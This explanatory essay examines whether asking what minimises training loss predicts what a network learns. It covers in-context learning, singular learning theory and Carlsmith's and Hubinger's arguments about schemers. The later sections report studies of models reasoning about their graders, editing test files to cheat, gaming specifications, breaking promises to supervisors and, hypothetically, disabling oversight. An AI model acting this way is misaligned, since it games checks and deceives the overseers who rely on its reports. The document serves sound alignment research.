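Longer training can also replace a more general method with a less general one. In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave transformers eight labelled pictures of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so a network could find a match and copy its label. Each character also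 kept the same label throughout training, so a network could instead store the labels in its weights.

Singh and colleagues tested which method a network was using by giving the characters new labels, 0 or 1, chosen afresh for each prompt, so that stored labels were useless. Accuracy rose well above chance, peaked and then declined, while the training loss kept falling. Earlier researchers had stopped the same experiment after 500,000 steps, before the peak, so they saw only the rise. Singh and colleagues continued most of their runs for 50 million steps. The decline occurred in both shallow and deep networks, and when the researchers replaced the pictures with word representations from Meta's LLaMA models.

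A moderate penalty on large weights prevented the decline throughout training, and the stored labels faded instead. The same data and long run can therefore lead to either method, depending on the penalty.

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues later examined what replaces in-context learning in two-layer transformers. The final method was a hybrid. The network remembered which label belonged to a character, but could give that label only if it appeared somewhere in the prompt, even beside the wrong picture. When the researchers swapped the two labels in a prompt, the network used the swapped labels early in training, but later gave the label it had memorised. Both methods were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences.

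In both in-context learning and the hybrid method, the second layer copies a label from the prompt to the output, and changes in the first layer determine which label it copies. This overlap helps explain why in-context learning appears at all if it is later replaced. Networks learned it very slowly from data that allowed no other method, but quickly when the researchers supplied a second layer from a network that had finished training on the usual data. The order of learning also matters, since a network that had fully learned the hybrid method did not then pick up in-context learning, even from data that favoured it.

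Singh and colleagues suspected that the hybrid replaces in-context learning because in-context learning is imperfect at matching two different drawings of the same character. They therefore trained networks on prompts that included an exact copy of the picture to be labelled. In-context learning then persisted in the small networks and showed no sign of declining in 12-layer transformers.

This experiment partly supports the loss-minimising argument. With long training, the network switched from one method to another that seems to have a slightly lower loss, and when the researchers removed the likely cause of the difference, the network kept the earlier method. But the argument predicts only which method the network uses at the end of training, and for millions of sequences before that, the network mainly used the earlier one.

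### Simple methods first

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied a task whose best possible method is known. Each prompt gave examples of a hidden rule that multiplied eight numbers by eight fixed weights and summed the results, with some noise added. The network had to predict the next answer. The rules came from a fixed set, and the researchers varied the size of the set from 1 to 32,768.

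One good method is ridge regression, which estimates the eight weights from the examples in the prompt and works for any rule. Another is to average the rules in the training set, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better. This specialised method has the lowest possible loss on the training rules, however many there are, but it does badly on new ones.

With only a few rules, the networks went straight to the specialised method. With 16 to 128 rules, they first came close to ridge regression and then moved towards the specialised method. With 362 or more, they reached ridge regression and stayed there until the run ended, even though its loss was slightly higher than that of the specialised method. Stopping early therefore changed the result only in the middle range.

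Liao, Liu and Tegmark found another regular sequence in networks that compute the L1 norm of a list of numbers, which is the sum of their absolute values. The L1 norm of 3 and −2 is 5. Liao, Liu and Tegmark (2023), in *Generating Interpretable Networks Using Hypernetworks*, identified three algorithms:

- The convexity algorithm adds up many units that respond to random combinations of the inputs. It gives only a rough answer.
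- The pudding algorithm doubles the sum of the positive numbers and subtracts the plain sum of all the numbers. For 3 and −2, that is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5.
- The double-sided algorithm uses one unit for the positive side of each input and another for the negative side, then adds them all up.

The convexity algorithm always appeared first. It then developed into one of the other two, and the pudding algorithm sometimes turned into the double-sided one. With settings that put more weight on simplicity, the convexity algorithm often lasted until the end of training.

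A second network, called a hypernetwork, generated these weights, and the researchers repeated the experiment with 33 random seeds. When they instead trained the same small network directly, it reached a lower loss with a much messier solution, which they think is a variant of the pudding algorithm. The fixed order may therefore be a property of the hypernetwork.

### The free-energy trade-off

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory offers a general reason why simple methods might come first. It describes a Bayesian learner, which starts with some probability on every possible setting of the weights and, after each example, shifts probability towards the settings that predicted that example well.

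How much probability a region of weights ends up with depends on its best loss and on how many nearby settings do almost as well. After n examples, only settings within about 1/n of the region's best loss keep much probability. The volume of settings within a small distance ε of the best loss shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient, the theory's measure of complexity. If the loss is w² for a single weight w, it stays below ε while w is between −√ε and √ε, so λ is ½. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. With ε = 1/n, the region's probability is roughly proportional to e^(−nL) × n^(−λ), where L is its best loss. The negative logarithm of this is the free energy:

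free energy ≈ n·L + λ·ln n

The learner is more likely to end up in the region with the lower free energy. Since n grows much faster than ln n, the main influence shifts from complexity to loss as the number of examples increases.

Suppose solution B has a loss 0.001 nats lower than solution A, but its λ is higher by 50.

| Examples | Cost of A's higher loss (0.001 × n) | Cost of B's complexity (50 × ln n) | Preferred solution |
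|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 461 | A |
| 100,000 | 100 | 576 | A |
| 670,000 | 670 | 671 | About equal |
| 2,000,000 | 2,000 | 725 | B |

B wins only beyond about 670,000 examples. If its advantage in loss were half as large, it would need about 1.4 million.

Carroll and colleagues explain their regression results this way, with ridge regression as A and the specialised method as B. As the number of training rules grows, the specialised method's advantage in loss shrinks and its complexity increases, so the switch should come later.

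At the scale of language models, the formula strongly favours lower loss. If each of Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens counted as an independent example, which is not quite right, a Bayesian learner would prefer the hypothetical reasoning predictor, with its advantage of 0.05 nats, even if its λ were up to 2.5 billion higher. For identifying the murderer in a detective novel, which gave an advantage of 0.00005 nats, the limit would be 2.5 million. For comparison, λ can be at most half the number of weights, or 35 billion for Chinchilla. A supporter of the loss-minimising argument could therefore defend it with singular learning theory if gradient descent behaved like a Bayesian learner.

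### Does gradient descent follow the trade-off?

Gradient descent only moves downhill from its current weights, so a region's low free energy doesn't matter if no downhill path leads there. *Math for AI safety* (2026) states that the theory holds exactly for Bayesian learning but doesn't directly apply to SGD.

There are mathematical reasons to expect some resemblance, such as the drift towards flatter places that Liu and colleagues attribute to the randomness of SGD. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) analyses a noisy relative of gradient descent and finds a similar drift towards places where more of the weights can vary without raising the loss. In *Almost Bayesian* (2025), Hennick and De Baerdemacker argue that late in training, with reasonable settings, SGD samples nearby weights much as a Bayesian learner would, except that the loss counts for more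 or less than it would for that learner and some regions are hard to reach. If the loss counted for only a tenth as much, the crossover in the example would move from 670,000 examples to 6.7 million. The limit on reachable regions matters more here, because Stanton and colleagues had already found that training a student network can miss a perfect solution altogether.

Carroll and colleagues tested their explanation by estimating λ in their trained transformers. As the theory predicts, λ for the specialised method rose with the number of rules and passed the value for ridge regression at about the point where networks began to approach ridge regression first. But the estimates stopped rising above 32 rules, which the theory does not predict. The formula also implies that every network should eventually leave ridge regression, but those with 362 or more rules never did. Carroll and colleagues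 suggest that these networks may have lacked capacity or training time, or that gradient descent may follow a different principle.

Grokking is harder to explain with this formula. If the memorised table and the general rule have the same training loss and the rule has a lower λ, the formula predicts the rule from the start, so it does not explain why networks memorise first. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) therefore use the theory only to rank the solutions, and attribute the timing of the switch to training dynamics. They also warn against treating n as training time, because the number of examples stays fixed in grokking experiments. In their small networks, estimates of λ followed the onset of good performance on new questions.

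Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tried to use free energy to predict when a network switches from one solution to another. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. The relationship between how long they took to grok and the change in free energy fitted the hypothesis but explained little of the variation. On a second task, the direction of the relationship depended on how Lakkapragada detected the switches. So far, the theory seems more useful for ranking solutions that training has already found than for predicting when a network will move between them.

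### From small networks to large language models

A network can grok only if it sees the same examples many times, which rarely happens in single-pass pretraining. Nanda and colleagues also found that with enough training data, the delay before generalisation disappeared and the training and held-out losses fell together. But popular facts and phrases still occur in many documents, so a language model could come to rely on memory for these and on general methods for the rest, even if it never sees the same document twice.

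Varma and colleagues expect transitions to be less sharp in realistic models than in networks trained on arithmetic. The arithmetic networks have one group of circuits that memorise and another that generalise, with no intermediate circuits. A language model needs circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and other tasks, and these differ widely in how fast they develop and how efficient they are. If circuits replace one another in many small steps at different times, the result could look like smooth progress.

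Some direct evidence comes from language models. The models in van der Wal and colleagues' runs relied on word frequencies early on, which may be a case of a simple method coming first, but the algorithms that Tigges and colleagues followed stayed much the same. The models in both studies had at most 2.8 billion parameters. *From Global to Local* (2025) reports the use of complexity estimates in even smaller language models, with up to 100 million parameters. *Math for AI safety* describes how such estimates jump at particular moments in training, as new internal structure forms.

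In 2023, Singh and colleagues warned that developers who overtrain small language models might lose in-context learning without noticing, because the training loss would keep improving. They had not tested any large language models. In their experiments, in-context learning lasted longer when there were more classes of character, and it peaked later and declined more slowly when some classes were much more common than others. Ordinary language has both properties, which may be why nobody had reported the effect in large models. Weight decay, which many developers use, could also help preserve in-context learning.

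Developers have since trained small models such as LFM2.5-350M for much longer. The 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues still relies on small transformers and pictures of characters, so its results can't show whether training for that long changes how a language model uses its prompt. To find out, a developer would have to save copies of the model throughout training and test them on prompts that contradict what the model has memorised.

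## Can one predict what training will produce by asking what would get the lowest loss?

People reason from low loss mainly to estimate how capable a network could become and to guess what motives it will have. Some versions of this reasoning assume that training ends near the lowest loss, while others assume much less.

### What perfect prediction would take

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argued against the idea that language models can't become much smarter than the people whose text they learn from. He pointed out that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Anyone can multiply two prime numbers and write down the product followed by the primes, but to predict the primes from the product, a network has to factor it. Similarly, a scientist writes up the results of an experiment after seeing them, but a network predicting that text has to guess the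 results without having seen them.

Suppose the text contains "100160063, 10007, 10009", a number followed by its two prime factors. A network that can't factor, and gives each digit of 10007 a probability of a tenth, has a total loss of 11.5 nats on those five digits, while one that can factor has a loss near zero. Yudkowsky granted that GPT models obviously wouldn't manage this with large primes. A perfect predictor would factor numbers of several hundred digits, but no known method could do that within one forward pass, so the network almost certainly can't either. Even with smaller numbers, training might never find a method, because half of a factoring procedure may predict the primes no better than guessing does, and then the gradient wouldn't lead towards the whole procedure.

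In the comments under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one reader defended a more modest version of the argument. The reader conceded that we can infer little from the minimum of a loss function about the loss a particular system can reach, but thought the argument depended only on the slope of the loss near human-level ability. Better prediction still lowers the loss there, so training continues to favour it. This argument is reasonable and holds even if training stops well short of the minimum, but we can't use it to predict how far the network will get or which algorithm it will use.

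Yudkowsky also thought it would be surprising if GPT models ended up thinking as humans do, because their task is different and harder. A reviewer of the post objected that its arguments concern the training task, while its title is a claim about what the trained networks are. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar point by comparing AIs with people. People are, in the same sense, predictors of their next sensory input, but knowing this doesn't tell us how they do arithmetic.

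The blog post *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* starts from the same premise as Yudkowsky but reaches the opposite conclusion about ability. A network trained on all recorded chess games would get its lowest loss by learning how every player plays, including the bad ones. The records take up several gigabytes, and the chess program Stockfish only 3 or 4 megabytes. The post infers that such a network would fill its weights with patterns nobody wants, and that language models will never become superintelligent for the same reason. Yudkowsky thinks predicting other people's mistakes takes more skill than making them. Both conclusions go beyond the premise, because what a network must know to predict every player doesn't settle how well it would play if someone then trained it to win.

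### How low loss enters the case for scheming

Carlsmith uses "reward" loosely for any training score, including a low loss, and his arguments about schemers depend on it to different degrees.

One of them, the counting argument, uses a high score only to rule goals out. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins during each task. A model that wants to collect those coins will score well, and so will one that wants a high score for its own sake. But a model with almost any long-term goal, from making paperclips to spreading happiness, might also score well if it expects good performance now to bring it power later. Far more of the high-scoring goals would then belong to schemers. Carlsmith gives this argument some weight, but he doesn't think a count of goals can be turned directly into a probability. Training may favour some goals over others, just as a man who prefers Mexican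 food may eat at a Mexican restaurant even in a town with ten times as many Chinese ones.

A second argument concerns a situationally aware model whose goal leads it to earn less reward than it could. Training could improve the score by changing the goal, and because so many long-term goals would lead to good performance, switching to one of them may be the smallest change that improves the score.

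A schemer's goal can be simpler than an honest model's, because there are so many possible schemer goals, but Carlsmith puts an upper limit on the difference. If a model has 2^50 concepts that could serve as goals, a 50-bit label can pick out any one of them, so the simpler goal saves at most about 50 parameters. The formula of Besiroglu and colleagues implies that adding 50 parameters to a trillion-parameter model would lower its loss by less than a trillionth of a nat.

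A schemer's extra reasoning probably costs more than that. The model has to work out that doing well in training serves its goal, and keep checking whether the time has come to act. If it also sabotages anything in the meantime, it has to avoid getting caught. Suppose all this took up 1 per cent of the same model's parameters, which is an invented figure. The formula then gives a loss about 0.0001 nats higher. After 15 trillion training tokens, the model would still be about 0.03 nats above its infinite-data limit, a gap nearly 300 times as large. (The formula describes text prediction, so it is only a rough guide to later stages of training.)

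Carlsmith also thinks the disadvantage of the extra reasoning outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal, though he suspects both may be too small to matter. Both could matter more early in training, when the model has less ability to spare. Developers could also deliberately increase the disadvantage, for instance by putting models under more time pressure.

### Holding the loss fixed

Hubinger defended a more careful way of reasoning about loss. He thinks training selects for some combination of low loss and whatever the inductive bias favours, but nobody knows the exact trade-off. One can therefore hold either the loss or the inductive bias fixed and study the other.

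A table with invented figures shows why this helps. Suppose the inductive bias works like a penalty on complexity, and training ends at the algorithm with the lowest sum of loss and penalty.

| Algorithm | Loss | Complexity | Total at 0.001 per unit | Total at 0.0001 per unit | Total at 0.00001 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristics | 2.10 | 100 | **2.200** | 2.110 | 2.101 |
| Mixture of heuristics and reasoning | 2.06 | 300 | 2.360 | **2.090** | 2.063 |
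| Pure reasoning | 2.05 | 1,000 | 3.050 | 2.150 | **2.060** |

Each algorithm is favoured under one of the three complexity penalties, so someone who doesn't know the penalty can't tell which algorithm to expect. But someone who can forecast a final loss of 2.06 doesn't need to know the penalty, because the mixture is the simplest algorithm that reaches that loss. Hubinger recommends taking the expected performance of powerful future models as given, then asking which algorithm the inductive bias favours at that level.

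Researchers can forecast loss quite well. The formulas of Busbridge and colleagues were accurate to about 0.02 nats, but even an error that small would be too large to distinguish the mixture from pure reasoning in this example.

Hubinger used the method to compare three kinds of model. A deceptive model has some long-term goal and deduces from it what training rewards. A sycophantic model acts on a stored description of what training rewards. An aligned model works out how to be aligned and acts accordingly. Hubinger was unsure whether the deceptive or the sycophantic model was easier to produce, but he thought both would probably beat the aligned one in most cases that matter.

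Turner at first called the method somewhat more reasonable than the usual argument, but said that most people who reason from loss don't use it. Hubinger replied that he shouldn't have to answer for other people's claims. After more thought, Turner rejected the method too. He denied that we know training selects for such a combination, at least in the sense Hubinger's argument requires.

Turner's objection has force because inductive bias, as usually defined, includes everything apart from the data that influences the result. On that definition, the claim that training selects for loss and inductive bias together is true of any outcome, so it predicts nothing. It becomes a real prediction once someone specifies the bias independently, for example as a preference for small weights. The evidence for that prediction is mixed. Long training in the grokking experiments tended to produce the algorithm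 with the lower sum of loss and weight penalty, but the networks of Chughtai and colleagues more often learned the representation with the higher sum.

Carlsmith also doubted that the two ways of holding something fixed are equally useful. He compared training to a buyer who is determined to find the cheapest house but also has other criteria that nobody understands well. He would predict the buyer's choice by looking at prices. This makes sense if the houses differ a lot in price, but it doesn't help much if thousands of them cost nearly the same.

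### What computation costs a network

Pope and Hubinger disagreed about what counts as simple. A short computer program can take a long time to run. For example, two lines of code are enough to add one a million times. If simplicity is measured by program length, a schemer might look simple, because it would store only a goal and work out the rest as needed. Pope's view was that each extra computation constrains the weights, which would mean that a neural network uses more of its parameters when it does more computation at run time. In a standard transformer, each layer has its own weights, so a network that performs the same operation in ten successive layers has to learn it ten times.

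Hubinger agreed that computation uses a network's resources in this way but replied that storing the results uses resources too. A network that memorises all sums up to 99 + 99 has to store 10,000 answers, while one adding circuit can produce them all. Similarly, deducing what training rewards might take fewer parameters than storing a detailed description of it. Nobody has measured what either requires in a large model.

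Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They reuse the same weights for each token, so long reasoning needs less duplicated machinery than it would in a single forward pass. Pope's point is therefore stronger for reasoning that has to happen within one pass.

### How much slack does training leave?

Carlsmith leaves open how strongly training pushes models towards a high score. If a model scores lower than it could, that is a strong reason not to expect training to produce it when training leaves little slack, but a weak reason when it leaves a lot. He compares low slack to a financial firm that fires anyone whose profits slip, and high slack to one whose employees only have to make some money sometimes.

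He guesses that pretraining leaves less slack than reinforcement learning, and that developers could reduce slack by training longer on more data. For pretraining, the estimated distance from the infinite-data limit roughly indicates how much slack remains. He leans towards preferring less slack because it makes the result more predictable. Slack alone gives no reason to expect that a model that falls short of the highest score will do so by being more honest, though some people hope that a model will learn to be honest even when raters reward flattery.

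Even if training reached the lowest possible loss, it could leave the model's goal undetermined. If every gold object in training is a coin, a model whose goal is to get gold objects of any kind scores as well as one whose goal is to get coins. Training for longer on the same examples won't separate them, but adding a single example with a gold cupcake might.

An algorithm can score well and still be hard for gradient descent to reach. To become a schemer, a model needs a long-term goal and the reasoning that connects this goal to doing well in training. Having only one of the two might not improve its score, in which case gradient descent's small steps would not produce a schemer. Carlsmith doesn't think anyone should rely on this barrier. But he thinks an ordinary model may be a messy set of habits aimed at the task in front of it, and that redirecting all of them towards long-term power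 would probably take more changes than making the model a better and more honest worker.

The next table compares the main versions of the argument on these points.

| Version | If training stops short of the minimum | Loss difference needed | What it assumes about the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network will do whatever a perfect predictor would | Fails | Larger than the remaining gap | Small steps lead to every such ability |
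| Training favours better prediction even beyond human level | Survives | Any that training can detect | Some small step still improves prediction |
| The simplest algorithm with the expected loss will win (Hubinger) | Survives if the forecast of the loss is right | None | The starting point hardly matters |
| Most high-scoring goals belong to schemers | Survives if schemers still score about as well as other models | None | Training is about equally likely to reach each goal |
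| Extra reasoning counts against schemers | Weakens | Large enough to outweigh the slack | Small steps can remove the reasoning or avoid it |

The first two versions concern ability, which loss predicts fairly well on average. The third concerns algorithms and the last two concern motives, so these three must also account for networks that produce the same outputs for different reasons. The counting argument depends on such networks, because it assumes that schemers and honest models look alike in training.

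### Why reward is a different case from prediction loss

Concerns about scheming mostly involve models that have gone through reinforcement learning after pretraining. In this stage, the model writes an answer, a grader scores it, and training makes answers with above-average scores more likely. A high reward differs from a low loss in ways that affect the argument.

The first difference is in how the slope depends on what the model already does. If p is the probability the model gives to an answer, R is that answer's reward and M is the model's average reward, then

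slope of the average reward with respect to the answer's logit = p × (R − M)

Suppose a model attempts a coding task honestly nearly every time and gets an average reward of 0.5. With probability 0.0001, it edits the file that contains the tests and gets a reward of 1. The slope is then 0.0001 × 0.5, or 0.00005. In 1,000 attempts, the model has a 90 per cent chance of never editing the file, so training would usually have no such edit to reinforce. If the probability were 0.1, the slope would be 0.045, about 900 times as large.

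With prediction loss, by contrast, the gradient is large when the actual next token is unlikely. If that token has a probability of only 0.0001, the slope of the loss with respect to its logit is −0.9999, nearly as steep as it can be. A network can therefore learn from text something it would never have produced by itself. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what the model already does occasionally, so its results depend more on the starting model.

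The second difference is that a grader can be wrong. In pretraining, the next token is already fixed, so a model can lower its loss on that token only by giving it a higher probability. In reinforcement learning, an answer can get a high score without being good, so a model that has learned how the grader works can raise its score without giving better answers.

The two also have different optima. To reach the lowest prediction loss, a model must assign the right probability to every possible continuation, but it can get the highest average reward by always giving a top-scoring answer, even if it ignores every other good answer.

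### Motives that look the same in training

In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, which is meant to predict an AI's motivations from the behaviour that training selects. A cognitive pattern is anything inside an AI that drives its actions, such as a goal or a habit. As a later post by one of them, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains, the model predicts that training will tend to keep the patterns whose actions do most to get those patterns selected.

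The post gives three kinds of pattern that would do well by this standard:

- Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something that leads directly to selection, such as reward.
- Schemers want selection as a means to long-term power, which they could use for almost any goal.
- Kludges are collections of narrower aims that happened to work in training, such as passing visible tests or saying what the user wants to hear.

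At their best, all three behave identically in training, including cheating whenever it lowers the loss, but they can behave very differently afterwards. A schemer might disable its oversight when it gets the chance, while a kludge would be unlikely to pursue a strategy so unlike anything it had learned.

This is considerably better than the simple argument from low loss, because it uses the pressure of training only to predict behaviour, and the behaviour does not determine the motive. Choosing between the three motives requires other information, such as how simple each is or how easily training reaches it.

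The post also says that the model leaves out many of the concrete ways a motive can arise. For example, an AI's reflection on what it wants might turn out to be the main influence on its motives. Likewise, culture explains a great deal of human motivation that selection among our ancestors does not. The post predicts something similar for AIs that can remember and communicate over long periods.

### Models that reason about their graders

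Researchers have since studied how reinforcement learning affects motives. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. During part of the reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, its chain of thought increasingly discussed how someone might be rewarding, grading or monitoring it. They call this metagaming, and it increased in ability tests, alignment tests and games. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a speaker compared an early and a late checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) from a run of this kind. Signs that the model thought it was being evaluated rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent.

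What a model writes about its graders may not drive its actions. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this directly by changing what models believed about the grader and measuring how their behaviour changed. The work was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming.

They made two copies of a model and trained each on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of programming and OpenAI's leadership preferred another, and in the other copy's documents these preferences were reversed. The documents described the preferences but never showed a model acting on them. If both copies then wrote code in the style the grader preferred in their own documents, they were following the grader over the leadership.

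The experiment requires the two authorities to conflict. In early trials, Højmark and colleagues gave models documents about one authority at a time, and the models assumed that other authorities wanted the same thing, so a model that adopted the grader's style might have been trying to please its users.

They applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's training, before any safety training. Besides the preferences of the grader and the leadership, the documents described the preferences of users and the requirements of an invented European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the tendency to follow the grader increased during training, whichever authority the grader conflicted with. Conflicts that did not involve the grader showed little change, so later checkpoints absorbing documents better does not fully explain the increase. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed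 on the other two.

In another experiment, the documents presented a conflict between honesty and completing the task. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
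| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The log-odds of a probability p, ln(p/(1 − p)), make changes near 0 or 100 per cent comparable with changes in the middle. In log-odds, beliefs about the grader affected the late checkpoint almost six times as much as the early one. A test in which the model could falsify a report showed a similar pattern.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short programming problems, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. The invented documents never mentioned this way of cheating, so the models seem to have learned something broader than one specific way to cheat.

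*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of models before and after training that included reinforcement learning. Specification gaming means meeting the literal requirements of a task while defeating its purpose. The later model in each pair did this 32 to 170 per cent more often. It was hard to tell whether the later models reasoned more about how to exploit a task or only wrote down more of their reasoning.

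These results support the loss-minimising argument to some extent. People who asked what would raise a model's reward had predicted that training could produce models that aim at the reward itself, and at least one large training run moved in that direction. Thinking about the grader also seems to raise the reward. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which interfering with Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader lowered its training reward.

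A more cautious reading is closer to Turner's picture of training as a series of local updates. A pretrained model has been trained on text about graders and tests, so its reasoning will sometimes involve them. If the answers that follow score above average, training makes such reasoning more frequent. This can happen even if training never gets close to the highest possible reward, and it depends heavily on the model's existing tendencies. One of the two models Redwood trained, gpt-oss-120b, favoured the grader to some extent even before that training.

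Both readings predict an increase, so the measurements so far don't distinguish between them. The readings differ on what would happen with much longer training, particularly on whether attention to the grader would displace a model's other motives. Højmark and colleagues caution that their evidence of an increase during training comes from a single run, and that most of their tasks were short and simple. Training on the documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways.

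The results also don't show that training produces schemers. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both models that want reward for its own sake and models that want it as a means to something else. A kludge of only narrow coding habits would be a poor explanation, because there would be no reason for its style to change with the grader's supposed taste. But a fitness-seeker and a schemer could both behave as the late checkpoint did.

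*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* is sceptical of the examples of metagaming in the transcripts that Schoen and Nitishinskaya published. It quotes a response saying that metagaming is not harmful in itself, and that successful cheating remained very rare across the training environments during the same period. Later training can also change the outcome. In a discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, one commenter noted that the released version of o3 scored lower than the two earlier checkpoints, and suggested that safety training was probably why.

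### Four questions for an argument from low loss

One first has to establish which loss the proposed algorithm would improve. Factoring large numbers would lower the prediction loss in pretraining. Editing a test file can raise the reward in reinforcement learning on coding tasks, but it doesn't help a network predict text. An argument that covers more than one kind of training therefore needs a separate reason for each.

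It also needs an estimate of how large the difference is compared with the slack. The difference can be large for editing the tests, which can turn a failure into a full score on a hard task. For scheming, even the sign of the difference is disputed, and by the rough figures above its size is at most a few ten-thousandths of a nat.

The frequency of the relevant input matters just as much, as in the example of the murderer in the detective novel. In reinforcement learning, it also matters how often the model tries the behaviour, because a behaviour it never tries earns no reward.

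Finally, training has to be able to reach the algorithm from its starting point. A pretrained model can already recognise a test file and edit it with a single command, so the first success may happen by chance alone. Nobody knows how many small, useful steps it would take to turn the same model into a schemer.
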